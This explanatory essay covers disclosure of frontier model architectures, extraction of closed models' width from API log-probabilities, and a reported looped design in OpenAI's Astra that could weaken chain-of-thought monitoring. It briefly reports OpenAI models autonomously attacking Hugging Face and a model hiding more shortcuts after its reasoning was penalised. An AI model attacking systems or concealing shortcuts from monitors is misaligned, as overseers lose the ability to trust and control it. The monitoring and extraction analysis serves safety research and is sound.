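Google has been somewhat more open about Gemini. In early 2024 it described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, meaning that the model routes each token to only some of its experts, and it used nearly the same words for the Gemini 2.5 models in 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) refers readers to the technical report on the 2.5 series for more detail, but that report's architecture section starts with the same description.

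The fullest architecture description is in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). It describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer that takes text, images and audio directly, and briefly explains why routing saves computation. It does not give the number of layers, experts or parameters. The card attributes part of the large improvement over earlier Gemini families to "developments to the model architecture" but does not describe them.

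Google says the architecture changed between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 in ways that mattered for performance, but the description of it stayed the same. A reader who relied only on that description would have missed the changes.

Later cards mostly refer back to earlier ones for architecture. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, refers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) refers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published a month later, names 3.6 Flash as the model's basis and mentions "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". That phrase could refer to a new training method, a new way of using compute to produce an answer, or a change in the network.

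Gemini 4 Argon has its own model card, dated October 13, 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index. Google's much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) came out the same month. The headings in its chapter on mitigations run from model training to trusted access, and none covers architecture. The Gemini 3 description cannot be assumed to apply to Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.1 Pro inherits that description through an explicit reference, but a new generation is the natural point for a developer to change the base design.

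### What the line rules out

If a developer truthfully calls a model a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, that description rules out little except a dense network, which uses all its parameters for every token, and a pure state-space model, which has no transformer layers.

The line from the Gemini 3 Pro card would be true of both Google's open Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model and Kimi K3, although their designs differ. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of open-weight models with 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, some dense and some with a mixture of experts. Raschka describes the mixture-of-experts model in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. It has 30 layers, of which 25 use sliding-window attention and five use global attention. Each layer has 128 experts, and a token goes to eight of them and to one shared expert. The model uses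 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters per token, or about 15%. Kimi K3, whose attention is mostly linear, uses less than 4%.

The description "mixture-of-experts" would also fit DiffusionGemma, a model Google released in June 2026 that does not write from left to right. Google built it on a Gemma 4 model, and both have 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. According to NVIDIA, DiffusionGemma generates 256 tokens in parallel, at more than 1,100 tokens per second on a single H100 chip. The two models therefore share a mixture-of-experts design but differ in something as basic as how they produce text.

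The line also doesn't rule out looping, because a router can send a token to a few experts on the first pass through a block and to other experts on the second. Nor does it rule out latent feedback. Google may well use none of these techniques in Gemini. But knowing that Gemini has experts barely helps a researcher work out whether its long reasoning has to pass through text.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* mentions next-token prediction, which makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 is a text diffusion model. The Gemini 3 Pro card has no equivalent statement.

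### The system cards of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's recent documents contain less about architecture. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, has a short section on data and training, which describes how OpenAI trained Astra on diverse datasets, filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to produce a long chain of thought before answering. The section does not mention a transformer, experts or layers. OpenAI revised the card several times in September, but none of the logged changes concerns the architecture.

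| Model | Document | Transformer? | Mixture of experts? | How it produces text | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Research paper, 2020 | Yes | No | Next token | 96 |
| GPT-4 | Technical report, 2023 | Yes | Not stated | Next token | Not stated |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Model card, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Training section of system card, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

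Two other OpenAI documents reveal a little about Astra's design. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". It doesn't mention architecture, but this isn't evidence against a new one, which could easily come under pre-training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. OpenAI therefore had the opportunity to change the design, but the summary doesn't show that it did.

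Anthropic and xAI also left out the architecture in the cards they published in 2025. Anthropic's system card for the Claude 4 models covers the training data, the training process and a long series of safety tests, and xAI's card for Grok 4 has a brief note on data. xAI had called Grok-1 an autoregressive transformer in 2023, so its cards became less specific as its models became more capable.

OpenAI does report on monitorability, which the architecture might affect. The Astra card states that the model's monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Such reporting is roughly what researchers had asked for. According to the news site TNW (2026), the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues called for developers to publish monitorability results in their system cards, with methods and limitations, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI co-wrote it.

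An outsider who reads the result cannot tell what caused it. Astra may be harder to monitor because it does more work per token, because reinforcement learning changed how it writes, or simply because a more capable model needs to write less. If reinforcement learning is the cause, a change in training might fix the problem in the next version, but if the cause is the extra work per token, the fix could require another network. The forum post *Why OpenAI's Astra Could Make AI Doom Harder to Prevent* leaves open how serious the problem is because the details of Astra's training are not public.

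### The case for secrecy

The GPT-4 technical report, published in 2023, gave competition and safety as OpenAI's reasons for withholding the architecture, naming competition first. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more salient reason at the time, though he expected safety to become more important. His statement is unusually candid and should carry more weight than the report's pairing of the two reasons.

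Developers have a commercial reason to withhold their architectures. Most of the cost of developing a new architecture comes from failed experiments, and a rival who learns which design worked at full scale can skip them, as the open developers who borrowed from DeepSeek did. Secrecy about architecture is also fairly effective. A competitor can imitate a model's behavior by training on its answers, but the answers do not show how the network produced them.

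Companies pay well for people who know these architectures. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper and was lead author of a paper on mixture-of-experts layers that same year. Google DeepMind cites both papers in the architecture entry of the Gemini 3 Pro model card. On June 17, 2026, OpenAI told its staff that Shazeer, by then a co-lead of Gemini, was joining from Google. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Shazeer was among the people he had most wanted to work with since the company began (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*).

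OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, confirmed that Shazeer leads architecture research there, according to Sina's *Transformer之父NoamShazeer离开谷歌加入OpenAI* (2026). *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*, by 龙, says, citing The Information, that his job is to explore new architectures and keep developing the transformer. It adds that Google had brought Shazeer and his team back only two years earlier in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

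The hire is good evidence that OpenAI thinks it can still gain an advantage through architecture. It reveals little about Astra, which came out eleven weeks later, because OpenAI had almost certainly fixed the model's basic design before he arrived. The hire also shows a limit of secrecy. Google published almost nothing about how Gemini 3 works inside, but one of the people who knew it best now works for a competitor. He may have to keep the details confidential, but he still knows which ideas were worth trying.

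Security is a weaker reason for withholding architecture than it first appears. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of its weights, and restricts access to them because a thief who had the weights could run the model without any of OpenAI's safeguards. Nobody could run the model from a description of its architecture, and someone who stole the weights could work out most of the architecture from them. Keeping the number of passes through a looped block secret might delay a thief briefly. Security is a stronger reason to withhold detailed engineering documents, which could help an attacker find weak points in the system that serves the model, but no model card would contain those documents.

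The remaining worry, a serious one specific to AI safety, is that publishing a technique spreads it. Suppose a developer finds that a kind of internal recurrence makes a model much better and also lets it reason further without writing out its reasoning. Publishing the full method would help every competitor build models that are harder to monitor. *Why OpenAI's Astra Could Make AI Doom Harder to Prevent* describes such a technique as a knob that lets developers add internal reasoning, and predicts strong competitive pressure to keep turning it as long as models improve. On that view, a developer that withholds the method slows its spread.

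But the basic idea is already public. The same post starts its explanation from a 2025 paper on scaling up computation through latent reasoning, and small looped models are available for download. A leading developer could add proof that the technique works at great scale, and the many adjustments that made it work. Once the press has reported that a successful model loops, rivals have a reason to try it whether or not the developer confirms the report. Staying silent then protects the competitively valuable adjustments but does little to stop the idea from spreading.

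### The case for disclosure

Google says in the Gemini 3 Pro card that it hopes more information about the training dataset, distribution and intended uses will give developers "deeper insights" and help them build more responsible applications. This argument for disclosure therefore does not extend to the architecture.

Google discloses more about Gemma's architecture than Gemini's because customers need the details to adopt Gemma. A company that wants to run Gemma 4 on its own machines has to know that the mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all 25.2 billion parameters, about 50 gigabytes at two bytes each, even though it uses only 3.8 billion per token. If the company wants to modify the model, its engineers also need the code. Gemini customers pay per token and don't need this information. The commercial pressure to disclose is therefore strongest for open models like Gemma, which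 matter least to the frontier.

Publishing also helps companies hire. Researchers build careers on work that others can read, and the Gemma 4 report credits 300 of them. Shazeer's case supports this indirectly, since OpenAI could judge his value partly from papers that Google had let him publish. Early-career researchers may find it hard to show their next employer what they did during years of secret work on a leading model. High salaries can compensate for that, and evidently do, because the most secretive companies have had no visible trouble attracting talent.

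Secrecy does the most harm to scientific checking. Anyone could verify that GPT-3's published dimensions add up to its stated size. OpenAI successfully predicted GPT-4's loss, and outsiders can see how well the curve fits on the published graph, but they cannot repeat the exercise because they lack the model, the data and the scale of the graph's horizontal axis.

OpenAI says in the Astra card that keeping chains of thought monitorable is a core goal of its research program. Whether its choice of architecture is consistent with that goal is a factual question, and OpenAI is asking outsiders to trust its answer. Being able to prove the answer would help OpenAI's credibility most if the architecture is consistent with the goal.

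Developers sometimes publish unflattering details when they think others can learn from them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Afterwards, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them more than tripled. This disclosure was specific, and more embarrassing than publishing a layer count would have been.

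### Does the safety reason cover everything?

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the same two reasons for every technical detail it withholds, but the details differ greatly in what a rival could do with them and in what a safety researcher could learn from them.

Safety is a serious reason to withhold a full design while the model is at the frontier. The complete dimensions, routing rules and training adjustments would help others build an equally capable system sooner, including people who would take fewer precautions. But this reason should weaken with time. Anyone can now download open models that far surpass GPT-4, so its layer count can no longer help anybody build something dangerous, yet OpenAI has still not published it. Habit or commercial caution explains continued secrecy about a model from 2023 better than safety does. xAI also has competitors, but it has been willing to open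 its older models.

At the opposite extreme, a developer can disclose only the name of the architecture family, such as "sparse mixture of experts". Competitors would have guessed this anyway, and Google has used the phrase repeatedly with no obvious harm to itself, so safety cannot be a reason to withhold it. Because the name reveals so little, it is also nearly worthless as a safety disclosure, and a developer should get little credit for providing it.

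Developers could disclose a model's maximum depth to help researchers while revealing very little to rivals. Suppose a developer stated that its model applies at most 96 blocks to a token and has no internal route from later layers back to earlier ones. Researchers would learn how long a chain of reasoning can get before it has to pass through text. Rivals still would not know whether the blocks are repeated or distinct, what type of attention the model uses, or how many experts it has.

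Anyone who knew both this figure and the width of a dense model could estimate its size from the product used above for GPT-3. The estimate fails for a mixture of experts, since most of the parameters are in experts whose number and width remain secret.

The number of blocks may not be the right measure for every design. Google DeepMind's safety researchers have proposed a more general one, opaque serial depth, for judging how far the argument that long reasoning needs text still applies to a new architecture. gdmalignment's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* reports that they then applied these ideas to DiffusionGemma, hoping to set standard practices for architectures with latent reasoning. DiffusionGemma is an open model, so outsiders can check the answer.

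Publishing a model's depth risks spreading a technique only if the depth is unusual. If most leading models apply about a hundred blocks per token and one developer announces a thousand, its competitors will conclude that great depth improves performance and start looking for the method. They would learn nothing from an announcement of 110. Developers with ordinary designs could therefore publish the number with almost no risk of helping competitors. If they did, another developer's refusal to publish would suggest that its design was unusual.

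A developer that considers even the absolute number too revealing could publish a ratio instead, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's compute. For example, it could divide the new model's depth by its predecessor's. OpenAI commented on Astra's depth in September 2026 without releasing the design, so it evidently thinks it can discuss one without disclosing the other.

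## Recovering a closed model's width from its outputs

For a short time, outsiders could measure a commercial model's width from its outputs, as two research groups showed in March 2024. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured five OpenAI models with the company's permission. Most of the group worked at Google DeepMind, and one member worked at OpenAI. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness and used it on a version of GPT-3.5 that the first group had not tested.

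### Why the scores reveal the width

A language model ends with a fixed matrix that turns a token's final state into one score for each entry in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wh$$

The state $h$ has $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the width, and the list of scores $z$ has one number per vocabulary entry. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries, while the largest GPT-3 model had a width of 12,288. Only $h$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the 100,000 scores can vary in at most $d$ independent ways.

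Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five words and a width of two, so each word has a row of two numbers in $W$. A word's score is the first number in its row times the first number in the state, plus the second number in its row times the second number in the state. The table gives the scores for three prompts that each produce a different state.

| Word | Row of $W$ | Scores for state (1, 2) | Scores for state (3, 1) | Scores for state (1, −3) |
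|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| river | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| collapsed | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| the | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| opened | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | −10 |

An outsider sees only the scores, not the states or the matrix. The first two lists of scores are not multiples of each other, so the width is at least two. The third list equals the second minus twice the first in every row (for "bridge", 3 − 2 × 1 = 1). Any further prompt would also give a weighted sum of the first two lists. The number of independent lists, called the rank, therefore stops growing at two, which is the width.

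If the width were three, the third list would almost certainly not have been a mixture of the first two. If the width were five or more, the lists could vary in all five directions, and the outsider would learn only that it is at least five. The method therefore needs a vocabulary larger than the width, which language models normally have.

Commercial models return log-probabilities instead of raw scores. Softmax followed by a logarithm subtracts the same number from every score in a list. In the first list that number is 5.19, so the scores 1, 2, 3, 0 and 5 become −4.19, −3.19, −2.19, −5.19 and −0.19. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that these shifts can raise the rank by at most one. Subtracting each list's average removes the shifts. In the first list, the raw scores and the log-probabilities both become −1.2, −0.2, 0.8, −2.2 and 2.8.

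Computers round their numbers, so no list is an exact mixture of the others. Both groups therefore used singular values, which measure how far the data spread in each independent direction. With enough prompts, the first $d$ singular values are large and the rest are close to zero. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models of known width, and for five of them the drop came at that width or one position away.

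The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was measured at 757. Its states hardly vary in eleven directions, and that small variation was lost to rounding. The method counts only the dimensions in which a model's states vary noticeably, which can be fewer than the model has. Corrupted outputs cause overestimates, since each one can look like a new direction.

### The widths measured in 2024

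| Model | Measured by | Width | Confirmed by OpenAI? | Approximate cost in US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | Carlini and colleagues | 1,024 | Yes | 1 |
| babbage | Carlini and colleagues | 2,048 | Yes | 2 |
| babbage-002 | Carlini and colleagues | 1,536 | Yes | 2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Carlini and colleagues | Withheld | Yes | 200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Carlini and colleagues | Withheld | Yes | 800 |
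| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | Finlayson and colleagues | At most about 4,650 | No | Under 1,000 |

OpenAI told Carlini and colleagues that all five of their results were exactly right. It asked them not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths, and they agreed and deleted their data. They published the other three because OpenAI had by then deprecated those models and they judged that disclosure would do no harm. The interfaces to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had the same weakness, but the group didn't have advance permission to test those models, so its paper gives no width for either.

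The group also recovered the whole final matrix of ada and babbage, for 4 and 12 dollars respectively, up to a linear transformation that no analysis of the scores can remove. It also showed that both models use LayerNorm, one of the two common ways to normalize the state before the final matrix. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the numbers in the state, which removes one dimension, and the dimension count for both models was one lower after a suitable correction. The group couldn't repeat the test on GPT-3.5 because it had already deleted that model's data.

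Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 and saw the singular values drop somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the width was 4,096, since developers often choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the excess. I find the guess weaker than the measurement. OpenAI had confirmed a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, which is not a power of two, and a width of 4,608 (36 attention heads of 128 numbers each) would fit the measured range without any corrupted outputs. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed GPT-3.5's width.

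They inferred from the width of 4,096 that GPT-3.5 probably used about seven billion parameters per token, as most known models of that width do. They added that the total could be much higher if the model is a mixture of experts. This inference depends on developers' usual choices, because width alone does not determine size. The formula used above for GPT-3 gives about 201 million parameters for a block of width 4,096, so 32 blocks hold 6.4 billion and 64 hold 12.9 billion.

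### How providers changed their interfaces

Two features of OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces (APIs) had made the measurements possible. One returned log-probabilities for the few likeliest tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues warned the providers in December 2023. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024. Both restricted the use of the two features together, which made the measurement much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

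A user noticed the change and reported in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that `logit_bias` still affected which token the model picked but no longer changed the log-probabilities it returned.

The restrictions also made outside oversight harder. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that the set of score lists a model can produce identifies its final matrix almost uniquely. A customer could use this to detect that a provider had retrained a model without announcing it, or was selling somebody else's open model as its own. They argued that providers should keep the access for this reason, and that knowing the width would not help a competitor build a better model. The second claim seems right to me, and OpenAI's decision to publish the widths of GPT-3 in 2020 supports it.

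Access has narrowed further since then. By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave out log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025). Forum users say that OpenAI's reasoning models have not returned them since the first, o1-preview. In 2026 some users got limited log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, though the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* is mostly about failed requests.

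Nobody appears to have published a new width for a leading closed model in 2025 or 2026, but the method has improved. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) showed that the order of the tokens from most to least likely can reveal the width without any probabilities. The demonstration used rankings of the entire vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens, from Pythia 70M, an open model with a width of 512. Commercial interfaces that list top tokens give only short lists, which protect the final matrix.

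A provider could also falsify the result. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding random numbers to its final state, with almost no effect on its predictions. Future measurements of this kind would therefore be most reliable if the provider confirmed them or did not know about them.

### Price and speed as clues to size

Customers can still see what a model costs and how fast it writes. To generate a token, a chip has to read from memory every weight that the token uses, which limits the speed:

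$$\text{tokens per second} \;\le\; \frac{\text{bytes the chips can read per second}}{\text{bytes of weights read per token}}$$

NVIDIA's H200 chip reads about 4.8 trillion bytes per second. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token at one byte each, a single H200 can generate at most 48 tokens per second for one user. Eight chips that divide the weights among them could reach 384, so one can't infer the number of parameters from an observed speed of 100 tokens per second without knowing the hardware. Providers can also raise the speed in other ways, such as having a small model draft several tokens that the large one then checks together.

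Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an Epoch AI newsletter, estimated GPT-4o's size from its speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil compared these figures with a model of the cost of running GPT-4 and smaller versions of it on H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour. The best match was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or roughly 200 billion total parameters. Erdil wrote that this could "easily be off by a factor of 2", which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

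Erdil guessed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced about 60 tokens per second and cost $15 per million tokens, had around 400 billion parameters, but gave no separate error range. The guess depends on Anthropic's profit margin, which Erdil had to assume.

These are estimates of total parameters, although the speed limit above depends on active ones. The two are hard to separate for a mixture-of-experts model because its price and speed depend on both. A provider processes many users' tokens at once, and the router sends them to different experts, so the chips read most of the network at every step. According to a follow-up newsletter from Epoch AI, such a model is cheaper to run than a dense model with the same number of total parameters, but more expensive than one with the same number of active parameters.

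Erdil's stated margin of error, a factor of two, may also be too narrow. The calculation scales down a GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters, the figure from the unconfirmed leaks. If GPT-4o used a much smaller share of its parameters for each token than the leaked design did, its total could be well above 400 billion at the same price and speed. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of the two models, so outsiders cannot check the estimates.

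### What lies below the final matrix

Models of the same width can have very different depths. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V3 both have a width of 7,168, but K3 has 93 layers and V3 has 61. Models of the same depth can also differ in width. The GPT-3 models with widths of 1,024 and 2,048 both have 24 layers.

A model's width limits how much information a hidden route could carry from one token to the next, but knowing the width doesn't show whether the model has such a route.

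Better access to the scores would not solve this. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that an outsider with full log-probabilities could recover the network's final state, up to a linear transformation. But many different computations can produce the same final state. Khilar (2026) shows this in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* with a small artificial network. The outputs left 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in one matrix undetermined, and Khilar could widen the feedforward layer from 32 units to 34 without changing any score beyond rounding error.

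The scores alone do not determine the number of layers either. For example, adding a block whose output is always zero makes the model one layer deeper and leaves every score unchanged, though a trained model is unlikely to contain such a block.

A model's outputs cannot reveal looping either. If a model runs 32 blocks twice, its weights can be copied into a network of 64 separate blocks, with blocks 33 to 64 identical to blocks 1 to 32. Both networks carry out the same operations in the same order, so they give the same scores for every prompt. Price and speed hardly help a customer distinguish a looped model from a larger ordinary one, because running 50 billion parameters twice per token takes about as much arithmetic as running 100 billion once, and usually requires reading about as much from memory. Tests of how well a model reasons without written steps come closer to what safety researchers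 want to know, but they also measure the result of the computation, not its layout.

For a looped model, researchers would also need to know how its passes share the KV cache, since sharing between different depths can let the model do long reasoning outside the text. The final matrix contains no information about this. The price of long prompts is weak evidence of the cache's size, but a small cache could come from sharing, compression or linear attention.

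## Astra: the report that OpenAI had built a looped transformer

Customers cannot tell from a closed model's answers whether it loops, so a claim that it does has to come from somebody inside the company. On September 1, 2026, The Information published *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which cited a person with knowledge of the model's development as saying that OpenAI's next model, Astra, used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours but did not say whether this was true. On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organizations.

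### Running the same blocks again

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, has a very simple loop. A token's state passes through its 22 transformer blocks in order, then through all of them again, before the model chooses the next token. Raschka unrolls this into 44 block applications, where the 23rd uses the weights of block 1, the 24th uses those of block 2, and so on. The second pass computes something new with the same weights because it starts from the state the first pass produced.

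Raschka traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied a single block repeatedly. *OpenAI Astra "Secret Technique" Actually a Decade Old*, by flyingpenguin, likewise objects to The Information's phrase "secret technique".

Newer designs differ in which blocks they repeat. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its whole stack of 48 blocks four times. Huginn, the model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping and colleagues, 2025), repeats only the middle of the network. Two first blocks run once, four shared blocks run many times, and two last blocks run once. Each pass through the shared blocks computes

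$$s_{r+1} = F\big(W\,[\,s_r\,;\,e\,]\big)$$

where $s_r$ is the token's state after $r$ passes, $e$ is the output of the two first blocks, and $F$ stands for the four shared blocks. The learned matrix $W$ merges the two lists into one of normal width, so the shared blocks get the original input afresh every time. With $R$ passes, a token goes through $2 + 4R + 2$ block applications.

| Model | Parameters | Distinct blocks | Passes | Block applications |
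|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8, of which 4 repeat | 32 | 132 |

Huginn's developers varied the number of passes at random during training, so whoever runs the model can choose 8, 32 or 64. At 64 passes, the model performs 260 block applications with the same weights. Performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levels off after about eight passes, while performance on math word problems and programming tasks keeps improving with more.

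In other designs, the network itself sets the number of passes. Ouro has a learned gate that selects which pass supplies the output, although the released code always computes all four. In *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), a small router assigns each token one, two or three passes, so that easy tokens can stop after fewer passes.

### What looping saves

Looping reduces the memory needed to store a model's weights. About a quarter of Nanbeige's three billion parameters are in its embedding and output layers, which leaves about 2.25 billion for the 22 blocks. An ordinary model with 44 blocks of the same size would have 4.5 billion parameters in its blocks and 5.25 billion in total, so the loop makes the model about 43% smaller.

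Looping does not save computation, because a token goes through 44 block applications whether or not the blocks are reused. It also does not shrink the KV cache in the usual design. Block 1 receives a different state on the second pass and produces different keys and values, so the software has to store both sets. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved its size, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

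A looped model can also store less knowledge than an ordinary model of the same depth. *Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka summarizes, measured memorization and reasoning separately. Repeating blocks barely changed how much a model could memorize but improved its results on multi-step math problems.

Whether looping is worthwhile depends on what it is compared with. Nanbeige's developers settled on two passes because more passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. Raschka notes that even with two passes, the model had only about 75% of a standard architecture's token efficiency, so it learned less from each training token.

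*SMELT*, a paper from September 2026 that Raschka also describes, makes a more careful comparison. The researchers ran the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model twice, which turns every 100 block applications into 150. They made the network narrower to offset the extra computation. If the computation in a block grows with the square of the width, the width has to fall to about 82% of the original. Narrowing removes parameters, so they added experts to restore the total, and they adjusted the attention heads to keep the cache comparable. From experiments on models with up to 54 billion parameters, they estimated that the looped design needs 6.8% to 18% less training compute to reach the same loss.

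Kahn (2026) gives a far larger figure in the Fortune article *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...*, writing that looped transformers have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but names no study. The range fits savings in weights much better than savings in computation. Compared with ordinary models of the same depth, Nanbeige stores 50% fewer block weights, Ouro 75% fewer, and Huginn at 32 passes 94% fewer, but none of the three does less computation.

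Early exits are another possible source of the figure, since Kahn mentions that tokens need not pass through every layer. In Mixture-of-Recursions, a token that leaves after the first of three passes skips two thirds of the work in the shared blocks. But that saving applies only to individual easy tokens. When both designs had the same training compute, the ordinary transformer did best at the smallest model size, and several of the results were very close at the largest compute budget. *SMELT* is the better guide to what a large developer could gain, because it holds computation per token, total parameters and cache size roughly constant.

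A gain of that size is worth having in a very expensive training run, but it would not explain a large increase in ability. Raschka attributes most of Astra's improvement to better training recipes and data.

### The alarm and the reply

The report came after several of OpenAI's models had autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the think tank AI Policy Network, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the only ways to piece together what happened, and called the use of recurrent depth "potentially reckless". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the attack, wrote that the news might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety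 to date".

Some of these reactions went further than the report. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, reproduces passages in which The Information wrote that the limitation "isn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra". The concern was what would happen if developers adopted and expanded the technique. The Information also reported that OpenAI was restricting its use of looping to keep the chain of thought legible. The reaction of Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, was closer to the report. According to *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*, he said he did not know whether Astra would be much harder to monitor, but feared that OpenAI could later increase the recurrence massively.

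Adler's red line was an informal norm. The Information pointed to the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which cites the Huginn research. But Korbak and colleagues only ask developers to weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting such a design. Tomek Korbak, the first author, worked at the UK AI Security Institute when the paper came out. By September 2026 he was at OpenAI and defending Astra.

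Pachocki posted his reply about four hours after the story was published. He feared that confused reporting would start "a race into unmonitorability" among developers. He wrote that OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, have a computation graph whose depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph is a diagram of all the operations a model performs, with arrows from each result to the operations that use it. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of arrows.

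This calmed some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true" but now wrote that the increase in hidden depth seemed minor. Greenblatt welcomed the transparency but asked for more information.

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence and that OpenAI, when asked for details, pointed back to his post. Other writers soon treated looping as established. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said they had limited it, and the newsletter Latent Space calls Astra "lightly looped" without giving a source. Latent Space's writers had early access to the model, but its answers would not have shown them whether it was looped. The OpenAI posts quoted in these articles do not confirm that Astra is looped.

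Other OpenAI staff were no clearer. Korbak wrote that it would be a dark day when a leading developer trained a "recurrent (or otherwise unmonitorable)" model at full scale, and that this day had not come. Taken literally, this contradicts the report. He more likely meant what researchers call neuralese, reasoning that a model carries out mostly in internal states. Micah Carroll of OpenAI explicitly denied neuralese. Joshua Achiam wrote, "I neither confirm nor deny any of it". The claim that Astra loops therefore still rests on a press report based on an anonymous source. It is plausible, since published research shows a modest benefit from looping and OpenAI's chief scientist passed up an easy chance to deny the claim.

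Kahn also reports that Pachocki promised more details of Astra's architecture. Pachocki wrote in the post that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes that I will write about soon". This supports Kahn's claim only if "that I will write about soon" refers to the architecture changes rather than to the reasons.

Pachocki's follow-up essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), published three days after the launch, fits the first reading. It gives three reasons: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter without any written reasoning. The essay does not describe Astra's architecture or give a layer or loop count. It comes closest when Pachocki says he hopes to understand the "forms of test-time compute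 the model uses", a phrase that would cover loops but also long chains of thought.

### What "within a factor of two of GPT-4" means

The reply compares Astra with a number that OpenAI has never published. If $D$ is Astra's depth and $G$ is GPT-4's, it says

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,G \;\le\; D \;\le\; 2\,G$$

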